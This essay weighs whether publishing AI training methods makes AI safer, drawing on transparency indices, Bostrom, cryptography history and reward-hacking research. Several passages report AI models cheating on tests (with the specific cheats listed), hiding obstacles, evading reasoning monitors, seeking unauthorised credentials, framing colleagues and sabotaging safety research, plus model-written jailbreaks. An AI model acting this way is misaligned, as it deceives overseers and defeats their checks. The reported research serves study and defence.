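# Does openly publishing AI methods make AI safer?

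## What does it mean to publish AI methods, and why might that make AI safer?

AI researchers have long published their work. A group that finds a better way to train a system writes a paper and posts it online, often with the code, and other groups repeat the work and build on it. Some researchers think this makes advanced AI less dangerous, because people outside a company can study what it is building, check it for mistakes and prepare for what comes next. Others think it adds to the danger, because a paper that helps a safety researcher also helps anyone who wants to build a more powerful system.

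An AI method is a technique or finding that developers use to build an AI system, such as a training algorithm, an architecture or a result about how performance grows with size. Publishing a method openly means describing it publicly in enough detail for others to study or reproduce it. Most of the debate concerns a few frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. These labs do both capability research, which aims to make systems more able, and safety research, which aims to find, understand or reduce the harm that a system could do.

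### How labs build a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

Training starts with pretraining. The lab collects a very large body of text and code and has the model predict it token by token. At each position, the training software records p, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model's score over N tokens is the average −(1/N) Σ log p, called log-perplexity, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts all the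 weights slightly to lower the score, and the cycle repeats with more text.

Nearly every step in building a language model involves a choice that counts as a method. One is the architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside the model. Most language models use the transformer, which Google researchers described in a 2017 paper. Another choice is how to filter and mix the training text. A third is how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more text, which DeepMind studied in its 2022 Chinchilla paper. A lab that already knows the right ratio avoids wasting an expensive training run on a poor one.

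After pretraining, a model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions or finish long tasks. Labs usually train it on worked examples and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts its weights according to a reward. The model might be rewarded, for example, for fixing a program so that it passes its tests. For tasks without a clear right answer, the reward often comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. The methods at this stage include the choice of tasks, the design of the reward, and the algorithm that updates the weights based on the reward.

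Rewards directly affect safety because a model learns whatever earns the reward, including tricks. The start-up Gray Swan measures this behaviour with a public tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026), Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Outsiders have little means of telling which training choices produced that gap.

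### Five things a lab can disclose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", each of them a matter of degree. He wrote that even the most open labs of the time could have gone further, for instance by installing always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could listen to research conversations. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues note in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023) that a lab can also choose whether to tell the public, screened applicants or a few trusted safety researchers, and whether to do so at once or in stages. Letting chosen outsiders use or study a system under set conditions, without giving it away, is called structured access.

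A lab can publish its methods in more or less detail. It can mention that it used reinforcement learning, describe the algorithm, or release the code and data others would need to repeat the training. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists the parts that a developer could open separately, including the pretraining data, the record of human preferences, the training code and the architecture. A lab can also publish a method without releasing the model, as DeepMind did when it published the Chinchilla scaling result but kept the weights private.

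A developer can also release a model's weights without publishing how it was trained. Open weights let anyone download the trained model and run or modify it, but they don't include the training text or the rewards used to train it. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, but they score 32 and 26 out of 100 on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates developers on how much they make public.

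Labs can also publish measurements of their progress without explaining how they achieved it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. According to Scripps News in *AI is now building its own successor* (2026), "leads" means Claude can carry a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a human mainly reviews. Readers learn how far automation has gone at Anthropic but almost nothing about how to copy it.

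Safety findings are also a separate matter. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months in which its models behaved in ways the company called unexpected or concerning, including concealing mistakes, fabricating a citation and seeking credentials without authorisation.

Finally, a lab can be open about what it is trying to achieve, who controls it, and what it has promised. For example, OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general left the original nonprofit in control of the new for-profit company and required the nonprofit to add one director with no seat on the company's board. Because the memorandum is public, critics could check whether OpenAI complied. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page, says the nonprofit met the requirement but objects that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now sit outside the company's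 board.

### What frontier labs publish and withhold at the end of 2026

By 2023 the leading labs were moving towards secrecy. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told TIME that the industry's culture of open publishing might have to end, and Anthropic wrote that it rarely published capability research.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. The two averages are hard to compare because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, and because only seven of the 23 companies they approached filed a report, down from 14 the year before. Still, some of the decline in disclosure is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions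 behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

For methods, the breakdown is more useful than the total. Thirty-four of the indicators cover what goes into a model, including its data, computing power, code, and training stages and objectives. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of those 34 points. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points on the indicators about the model itself, which cover details such as its size and architecture.

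IBM is the main exception. It scored 95 for its Granite 3.3 model, which was possible only by earning all 34 points for what goes into a model. To earn them, a developer has to name every stage of training and its objective, describe the data closely enough for outsiders to replicate it, and release code with which others can train and run the model. A developer can also earn a point for a fact it lacks by naming the supplier who has it, so a full score doesn't guarantee full disclosure. IBM sells mainly to businesses and is not competing to have the most capable model, so publishing its methods probably hurts its business less than it would hurt OpenAI's.

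The index examined models from the first half of 2025, which are old by the field's standards. More recent evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which labs report their tests of a new model's capabilities and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has more than 70 pages. Its section on data and training starts on page 6 and ends by page 7. The chapters on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and on whether people can monitor its reasoning fill roughly fifty pages, including about a page on training the model in values. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) also has only one heading for data and training, alongside many on biological risk, cybersecurity, self-improvement and safeguards. Page counts are a crude measure, but nobody could explain how to reproduce a frontier model in one or two pages.

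In what it does publish, OpenAI reports weaknesses in its models fairly plainly, while guarding against attempts to copy them. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the November card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI as saying that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. OpenAI also wrote that it had strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

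This openness about safety has two limits. According to iAfrica, most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own testing, which is why Gray Swan set up an independent tracker. And OpenAI's incident reporting is voluntary, since no disclosure standard yet covers the whole industry.

### Four arguments for publication, and the main objection

The case for publishing methods rests on four arguments, and each has at least a partial champion.

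The most common argument that publishing makes AI safer is that outside researchers can work on the dangers of a lab's systems only if they know enough about how the lab builds them. Bostrom takes this argument seriously because outsiders are less likely to share the lab's optimism about its own product and are relatively more interested in safety as a public good.

A related argument is that publication puts a method in front of many readers, some of whom will notice errors its inventors missed. Basdevant and colleagues, including Yann LeCun (then at Meta), list "widespread scrutiny" among the reasons for openness.

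Publishing methods might also reduce suspicion between rivals, since a lab that cannot see what its competitors are doing may assume the worst and hurry. The Hindustan Times reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar argument when he published the company's record of log-perplexity scores as a basis for shared limits on development, although he released the measurements and not the methods.

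Last, when methods are kept secret, whoever makes a breakthrough gains a lead over its rivals, and that developer may be the least careful in the field. Publishing the method prevents that lead. The closest to a prominent advocate of this argument is Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", though he was more worried about concentrated power than about carelessness.

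The main objection is that publishing methods also helps everyone build AI faster. An outsider who reads a training recipe to look for flaws can also use it to train a stronger model. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the Chinchilla paper may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models. They add that a lab can't take back a method it has published, whereas it can still publish later what it holds back today.

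The strength of the objection depends on what the lab discloses. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was "unambiguously good" as long as it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness, and he generally welcomed openness about goals and governance. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may also intensify a race among developers. His most serious doubts were about openness in science and source code, which he feared would leave the leading developer no room to slow down. Most AI methods fall into this category, which frontier labs have largely stopped publishing.

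## Do outside safety researchers need the labs' own methods?

Many of the failures that worry safety researchers come from training. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to edit the tests. Anyone who uses the finished model can notice this behaviour, but to find out why it appeared and which change in training would prevent it, a researcher has to train a model in a similar way, alter one thing at a time and compare the results. To do that, they need to know how the lab trained its model. An outsider who guesses wrongly may spend months on a failure that the lab's models don't have, or miss one that does occur in them.

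Even a small detail of a training method can matter for safety. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, trained openly available models on programming problems that the models could pass by cheating. They varied the strength, β, of the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its starting version during training. With β at zero, the models tended to discuss the cheat in their written reasoning before using it. With β at 0.02, a model with 7 billion parameters cheated about as often, but its reasoning was much more likely to describe an honest attempt at the problem. A company that reads its model's reasoning to catch cheats would miss many more of them in the model trained with the penalty.

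Outsiders don't know which penalty, if any, a frontier lab uses. But Golechha and colleagues tried the comparison on only two models and did not claim to have shown that the penalty was the cause.

Researchers can study many safety questions without knowing how a model was trained. For example, anyone with an account can test whether a model will explain how to make explosives. The strength of the safety argument for publishing methods therefore depends on how much useful safety work requires that knowledge. We can check this with reasoning models, because one company kept its training method secret and another published one.

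### Outside research on reasoning models after DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Outside researchers could question o1 and grade its answers, but they could not train a comparable model and watch how its behaviour changed during training.

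Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, along with the model's weights and a paper on how the company had trained it. DeepSeek started from its existing language model, V3, and had it attempt problems whose answers a computer could check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek had introduced in an earlier paper.

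GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns a reward r_i, its advantage is A_i = (r_i − m) / s, where m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four versions of a program and two of them pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The calculation is the same whether a passing version solved the problem or tampered with the tests. If all four versions pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts.

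Outsiders began publishing safety studies of R1 within weeks, and the quickest ones did not use DeepSeek's published recipe. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) ran an automated testing tool called ASTRAL on a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 and on a beta version of o3-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model. They judged 12% of the R1 version's responses unsafe, against 1.2% for o3-mini. The study needed only the ability to use the two models, so the same procedure worked on both even though OpenAI kept its recipe secret. They called their assessment preliminary, and the 12% does not describe the full R1, because the version they tested was a Llama model from Meta that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

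*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared models before and after DeepSeek trained them to imitate R1's outputs, and found that this training made them less safe in every safety test. To make the comparison, the researchers needed the weights and one detail of DeepSeek's method, which was the model it had started from. The paper also found that R1's visible reasoning sometimes contained harmful material that its final answer left out. Outsiders could not check o1 for the same problem because OpenAI did not show them its raw reasoning.

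The experiments in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) depended on openness in a similar way. The researchers had R1 write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. These worked on R1 itself and on two smaller models, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This only required using the models. The researchers also reported some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3. Because DeepSeek had disclosed that it built R1 from V3, they could ask whether reasoning training itself weakens safety. But comparing the two finished models could not settle the question, since DeepSeek had not given R1 extensive safety training, and that alone might explain the gap.

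In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and warned that users could jailbreak it or remove its protections with further training. The outside studies mostly added detail about a weakness the company had already described.

Researchers who want to watch a failure develop do need a training method. For *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on tasks with a loophole. They cut the model's reasoning short at different points, made it answer and measured the reward it still earned. A model that solves the problem honestly needs most of its reasoning, while one that uses the loophole can succeed early. The score based on this test stayed flat when the model was honest and rose sharply once it began to cheat. The team saw the same pattern with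 two published algorithms, RLOO in the main experiments and GRPO in a repeat.

This kind of study depends on both a published training method and open weights, but not on R1 in particular, because RLOO was already public. DeepSeek's paper did more to show outsiders which method was worth studying than to make the experiments possible.

### Reward hacking in Anthropic's production training

A November 2025 Anthropic study is better evidence that some findings require inside knowledge. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues let models learn to cheat in coding environments from the company's real training runs. The models then misbehaved in ways unrelated to coding tests. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), they reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread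 from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour.

MacDiarmid's team gave the models information about the available cheats. In one version of the experiment, the team described the cheats in the prompt, and in the other it first trained the models on artificial documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, that mentioned them. The three cheats were creating an object that compares as equal to anything, ending the program with a success code before the tests run, and planting a file that rewrites the test report. The team then measured misalignment with six evaluations.

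They also found a remedy, inoculation prompting, in which they state in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat but does not become more broadly misaligned, probably because cheating with permission is less likely to teach it that it is a bad actor.

Outside researchers could have thought of this experiment, but they could not have run it on Anthropic's environments or on Claude. Golechha and colleagues wrote that they did not know the details of Anthropic's later training stages or its environments, and had no access to Claude's weights. They could not tell whether the result held for other models, which they called "a blocker" for their follow-up work, so they rebuilt the experiment from openly available parts.

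The AISI team used two model families. Olmo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its whole training process, including intermediate versions of the model, so the team could intervene at the same stage as Anthropic. GPT-OSS comes from OpenAI, which released only the finished weights. The team took coding problems from a public collection and kept only hard ones, which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 5% of the time. They trained the models with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO.

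The cheating reappeared when the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, with all four models learning to cheat at most settings of the KL penalty. When the models' only information about the cheats came from about 70,000 artificial documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The broader misalignment was much less consistent. Averaged over the evaluations, the worst models with prompted cheats gave misaligned responses 4.0% to 6.4% of the time, and the Olmo models trained on documents did so 5.7% to 12.8% of the time. Most of the rise came from a scenario in which the model can frame a human colleague, where one run reached 65% and others stayed between 15% and 39%. The team also accidentally ran a setting that combined prompts and documents, and there the largest GPT-OSS model became significantly less misaligned than before training.

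Golechha and colleagues could not say why their results were weaker than Anthropic's. Their models may have been too small, or their three cheats too easy to memorise. They also used one stricter grader in place of Anthropic's graders, which sometimes marked gibberish or confusion from smaller models as misaligned. Any of these could account for part of the difference, but nobody outside Anthropic can check which does without its environments.

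Jose and Stastny, working with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had more success. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a model could pass only by cheating. The cheating rate reached about 100%, and misalignment rose along with it. The five cheating runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a misalignment scale from zero to one. Inoculation prompting brought the scores down to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat.

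The two outside teams disagree about that remedy. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation prompting. When they compared six versions of the prompt on the smaller Olmo model, runs with inoculation prompts had the highest misalignment on two of the evaluations. The teams used different models, problems and graders, and the AISI comparison used a KL penalty that the team later came to think had lowered misalignment overall. A lab deciding whether to rely on the remedy would want to know which experiment is closer to its own training, which Anthropic can determine for Claude but the outside teams cannot.

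Inside knowledge doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning. The model became more deceptive about its use of tools as training went on, but it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. The labs trained different models in different ways and used different tests, so a finding from one lab's production training may not transfer to another's. If so, outsiders would need recipes from several labs, not just one open recipe such as DeepSeek's.

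The outside teams extended Anthropic's work as well as repeating it. Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could protect a model by first training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to accept the idea, describing cheating favourably and holding to that view when challenged. Yet once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had seen no such documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. A lab that judges its training by asking the model what it believes could therefore be misled.

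Jose and Stastny acknowledge limits to their warning. They studied one model in one environment. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution that includes the inoculation idea, probably with far more text than the 200 million tokens they used, and training on that scale might work where theirs failed. To learn whether the problem affects Claude, they would need to know how Anthropic trains on the constitution.

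Anthropic's finding was useful to other developers even without the recipe. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites it at the start of an account of how a developer checked its own training environments. The developer made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One published environment gave away the correct fix through the project's version history, and another returned the names of hidden tests. Any developer can search for faults like these once it knows that cheating in training may have wider consequences.

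### Open tools as a partial substitute

Outside studies of reward hacking build on one another. Golechha and colleagues used an open-source library that already contained a version of GRPO, and they released their coding environments, artificial documents and some of their trained models. They kept back their training code, which depended on AISI's internal systems, but published the settings and a step-by-step guide. Jose and Stastny adapted two of the AISI team's evaluations and combined them with Petri, an auditing tool released by Anthropic in which one model invents difficult scenarios for another. By November 2026, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) had trained the smaller GPT-OSS model in coding environments that another outside team had built, and found that giving a model a character beforehand did not stop it from cheating.

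Researchers, engineers and policy specialists had argued for this kind of sharing at the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the meeting and the preparation for it, argues that openness improves safety by allowing independent scrutiny and letting many groups build their own protections. It compares AI with cybersecurity, where, according to the US agency CISA, most specialists think open security tools help defenders more than attackers.

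Some outside safety research requires very little disclosure from the labs. To measure how well a content filter works, a researcher needs the probability the filter assigned to each item, because the balance between missed harms and false alarms depends on the threshold. Some commercial services returned only a verdict, which made the standard measurements impossible. The companies could have supplied the probabilities without publishing their weights or methods.

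François and colleagues praise Gemma Scope, a set of Google DeepMind tools that break down a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Researchers can use these tools because DeepMind also released the weights of Gemma 2. François and colleagues also point out that companies selling access to closed models usually build in some safety filters, while people who deploy open models often have to assemble their own from tools that may not work together.

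The convening's case for openness is strong for tools and weights, but it supports publishing the labs' training methods only indirectly. François and colleagues understand openness as transparent weights, interoperable tools and public governance. The comparison with cybersecurity also fits tools better than methods, because a content filter is mainly useful for defence, while a training method like GRPO is mainly useful for making models more capable.

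Labs can also publish copies of the failures they want outsiders to study. Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward while concealing this, then asked four teams to investigate it. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released an open version, with its training data, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so anyone can test methods for finding hidden objectives. This lets outsiders practise detecting a known fault, but to discover faults the lab has not thought of, they would need to study the real training process, perhaps under structured access.

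### Would outsiders help safety more than capability?

The main objection to publishing methods is that capability researchers benefit too, as they did with GRPO. After DeepSeek published the algorithm, a team at ByteDance improved it and published the result as DAPO, which the AISI team then used in its safety experiments.

Bostrom raised this objection in 2017. If secrecy keeps outside experts from making a system safer, it also keeps them from making it more effective, so at first glance the two effects may cancel out. Publication would then speed up both kinds of research without favouring either.

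Bostrom offered two reasons why safety might still gain more. One is that optimistic developers can deceive themselves about a system's safety for longer than about its capability. They get frequent, objective feedback about capability, because a model either solves a problem or it doesn't, but they get less of it about safety. Outsiders who don't share their optimism would therefore correct judgements of safety more than judgements of capability. Bostrom compared this with a dispute in biology, in which flu researchers and epidemiologists disagreed about whether it was wise to do experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible.

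His other reason is that safety is a public good. Everyone benefits from it, but the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Insiders gain more from a better product, so outsiders and the people who fund them are likely to put a larger share of their effort into safety.

Bostrom saw weaknesses in this second argument. Outsiders also want to build careers, and capability work may be more fun or a better way to show skill. For an unusually altruistic lab, the argument favors secrecy, since opening up would bring in people who care less about safety than its own staff. But he added that most groups will think of themselves as unusually altruistic whether or not they are, so labs could easily use this exception to excuse secrecy.

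The effect of publishing methods depends on how many of the outsiders who use them work on safety, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the labs employ 50 safety researchers and 950 capability researchers, and 500 outsiders start using the labs' published methods. If 25 of the outsiders work on safety, the same share as in the labs, both kinds of research grow by half, which is Bostrom's tie. If the outsiders care more about safety and 100 of them work on it, the number of safety researchers triples to 150, while the number of capability researchers rises by 42% to 1,350. Safety's share of all researchers then doubles from 5% to 10%.

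Publication also speeds up capability research, which leaves the world less time to prepare. Suppose dangerously advanced AI requires 9,500 researcher-years of capability work. Under secrecy, 950 researchers finish it in ten years, while with publication, 1,350 researchers finish it in about seven. Safety researchers still do more work in the shorter time, about 1,056 researcher-years instead of 500. Publication is therefore better for safety if safety work can be divided easily among many people.

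Bostrom gave reasons to doubt that open publishing makes AI safer. Safety research may be harder to split up than capability research. If its steps must be done in order and take eight years however many people join, the work would be finished in time if advanced AI arrived in ten years, but not if it arrived in seven. Governments also need time to build institutions and agree on rules, and 100 more safety researchers would not shorten that by much. Bostrom also thought that the safety field was growing faster than the capability field in 2017. If that would have continued with or without open publishing, a later arrival of advanced AI would mean a larger share of researchers working on safety by then.

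He also noted that safety research is likely to be fairly open anyway, so it has less to gain from further openness. In the invented example, suppose that 80 of the 100 outside safety researchers would have done equally useful work without the labs' methods. Under secrecy, 130 safety researchers would then do 1,300 researcher-years of work in ten years. Publication adds only 20 people and cuts the time to about seven years, so the total falls to 1,056. With these numbers, publication reduces total safety work if more than 55 of the 100 would have done equally useful work anyway.

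The R1 studies suggest that outside researchers could do much safety research without the labs' methods, since the fastest of those studies needed only a model to test. The studies that trained models to cheat suggest that outsiders can do less of the research into causes without those methods, since Golechha and colleagues could not get very far without more information.

But the example probably exaggerates the speed-up. Capability research needs computing power as well as people, and outsiders who read a paper do not have a frontier lab's data centres. If 400 more capability researchers shortened the ten years by only about one year, 150 safety researchers would do roughly 1,360 researcher-years of work, slightly more than the 1,300 under secrecy. Bostrom himself expected more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development, and he gave more weight to its effect on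 competition between developers.

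## Does publication let outsiders catch mistakes that a lab misses?

Outsiders can also check a lab's work. A lab may wrongly believe that its training makes a model honest, or that its tests would reveal a dangerous skill. Outsiders can correct such a mistake only if the lab states its claim precisely enough that someone could prove it false, a person with nothing to lose from the answer tests it, and the result reaches people who can change the system.

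Secrecy can block any of these steps. If a lab says only that it used better safety techniques, nobody can design an experiment to disprove the claim. If it states the claim precisely but keeps the method secret, only its employees can run the test, and their bonuses and launch dates may depend on the result. If an employee finds a fault, a manager can dismiss the finding without anyone outside the lab knowing.

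In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the engineering professor Arthur Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for the sake of prestige, politics or money. He argued that in open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals, but in a secret project the dispute almost always becomes a political fight, which the stronger side wins. By this reasoning, a frontier lab may need outsiders to question the safety of a product it has already promised to investors, but not to find a bug that crashes its training run.

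### Open and secret ciphers

Cryptography is a useful test because cryptographers have tried both openness and secrecy for decades. A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a string of bits that only the sender and receiver know. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers still judge ciphers this way, partly because a stolen key is much easier to replace than a stolen design. If a design has to survive disclosure anyway, its makers lose little by publishing it, and they gain the help of everyone who tries to break it.

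The US standards agency, NIST, relied on outside cryptographers to find flaws when it chose a new national cipher. In 1997 it invited anyone to submit a design that it could make public, and it accepted 15. In August 1998, 200 cryptographers gathered for the first conference (Roback and Dworkin, 1999). *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists major attacks on five of the ciphers by the following spring. One attack on a cipher called MAGENTA needed the encrypted versions of about 2^64 messages. Nobody could collect that many in practice, but it was still a serious flaw, because a cipher with a 128-bit key should force an attacker to try about 2^128 keys. NIST confirmed the attacks on MAGENTA and on another cipher, LOKI97, and dropped all five ciphers, which were also among the slowest.

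NIST chose a cipher called Rijndael through a competition in October 2000 and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the next year. By 2020 NIST's testing programme had validated more than 5,700 implementations. The competition probably worked as well as it did because entrants could improve their own chances by finding faults in rivals' ciphers. Naughton's *Why openness is best* quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who could not think of any cryptographic system developed in secret that proved free of flaws once outsiders saw it.

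The history of the previous standard, DES, gives more support to secrecy. IBM designed it around 1974, and the US government published the whole algorithm but not the reasoning behind it. Twenty years later, Coppersmith (1994), a member of the design team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that by 1974 IBM already knew of a powerful codebreaking method, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had designed DES to resist it.

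DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round combines part of the message with part of the key using XOR (⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. It then feeds the result into tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't follow a single message through the rounds, but can follow the difference between two messages, because the key cancels out: (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

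For any given difference between two inputs to an S-box, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible differences between the outputs. A perfectly even S-box would produce each output difference twice. Real ones are uneven, so the attacker looks for output differences that occur more often than that and links them into a chain across the rounds. IBM's designers allowed no output difference to occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so each S-box in the chain cuts the attacker's odds to a quarter or less of what they were. The designers also arranged the connections between rounds so that any chain would run through many S-boxes.

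Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, developed the attack independently and published it around 1990. To break DES with it, they needed the encrypted versions of more than 100 trillion messages of their own choosing, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. IBM's team had been right, and about 15 years ahead of the open literature. It had kept quiet after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, because the technique worked against many ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage if it were published.

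That silence hurt other cipher designers. Biham and Shamir wrote in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that the ciphers that came after DES relied on "ad-hoc heuristic arguments". An attacker could break the original version of FEAL, a cipher published by the Japanese company NTT, with only eight chosen messages. The silence also led many people to speculate that DES contained a hidden trap door. They were wrong about the S-boxes, but the NSA did try to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, according to an encyclopedia entry in the offline library SolarSPELL. The two settled on 56 bits, which left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try as the original design.

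Five years before Coppersmith's disclosure, Kantrowitz used the NSA as an example to support the opposite conclusion. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, had objected to open research on cryptography because a few mathematicians with no access to secrets might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that if a small open programme could find flaws that those countries' best secret efforts had missed, it could also find flaws that the NSA had missed. He proposed that governments fund open research alongside their secret programmes but keep the two apart, so that the open researchers would have no secrets to leak.

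He accepted that secrecy can work for a short time, because an organisation formed in an emergency, as in the Second World War, still has the habits of open science. But he thought that over the years insiders learn to use secrecy to hide failures and advance their careers, and the organisation gets worse at correcting its errors.

Will Bradshaw, in *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, was sympathetic to Kantrowitz but not convinced. He pointed out that Kantrowitz gives few examples and fewer sources, and doesn't explain why private companies, which usually develop products in secret, don't fail in the same way. A commenter on the essay argued that the case depends on whether the damage from secrecy grows over time. If it stays roughly constant, an organisation may be right to accept it. The commenter saw no dramatic decline at the NSA or at defence contractors after 30 years of secrecy,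 and Bradshaw agreed that whether the damage grows was probably the main uncertainty. DES is slight evidence against Kantrowitz on this point, since the NSA was already more than 20 years old when it discussed the attack with IBM.

Frontier labs resemble the private companies in Bradshaw's objection. Companies can probably develop products in secret partly because customers correct them after launch, by refusing to buy what doesn't work. Customers correct errors about capability better than errors about safety, and safety is also where Bostrom expected developers to deceive themselves for longest. AI is also harder to check than cryptography. Anyone with a desktop computer can confirm that an attack on a cipher succeeds, but two careful teams can disagree about whether a model is misaligned, as the outside studies of reward hacking did.

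### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 outsiders reported a fault they had found in a leading lab's model. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, through a service that OpenAI sells. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of their 6,000 examples was a request for help with Python programming and an answer that contained security holes. The new model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. The team named this emergent misalignment. Nine months later, Anthropic reported that reward hacking could cause it too.

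*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how Betley's team measured the misalignment. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and 6% of the time on a set of 48 it had fixed in advance. In a control experiment, the team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared, apparently because the model had learned from the intention behind the code rather than from the code itself.

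Within four months OpenAI had reproduced the result and published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Its researchers found the same effect when they trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and personal finance. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o with no safety training was about equally vulnerable, so safety training neither caused the effect nor protected against it.

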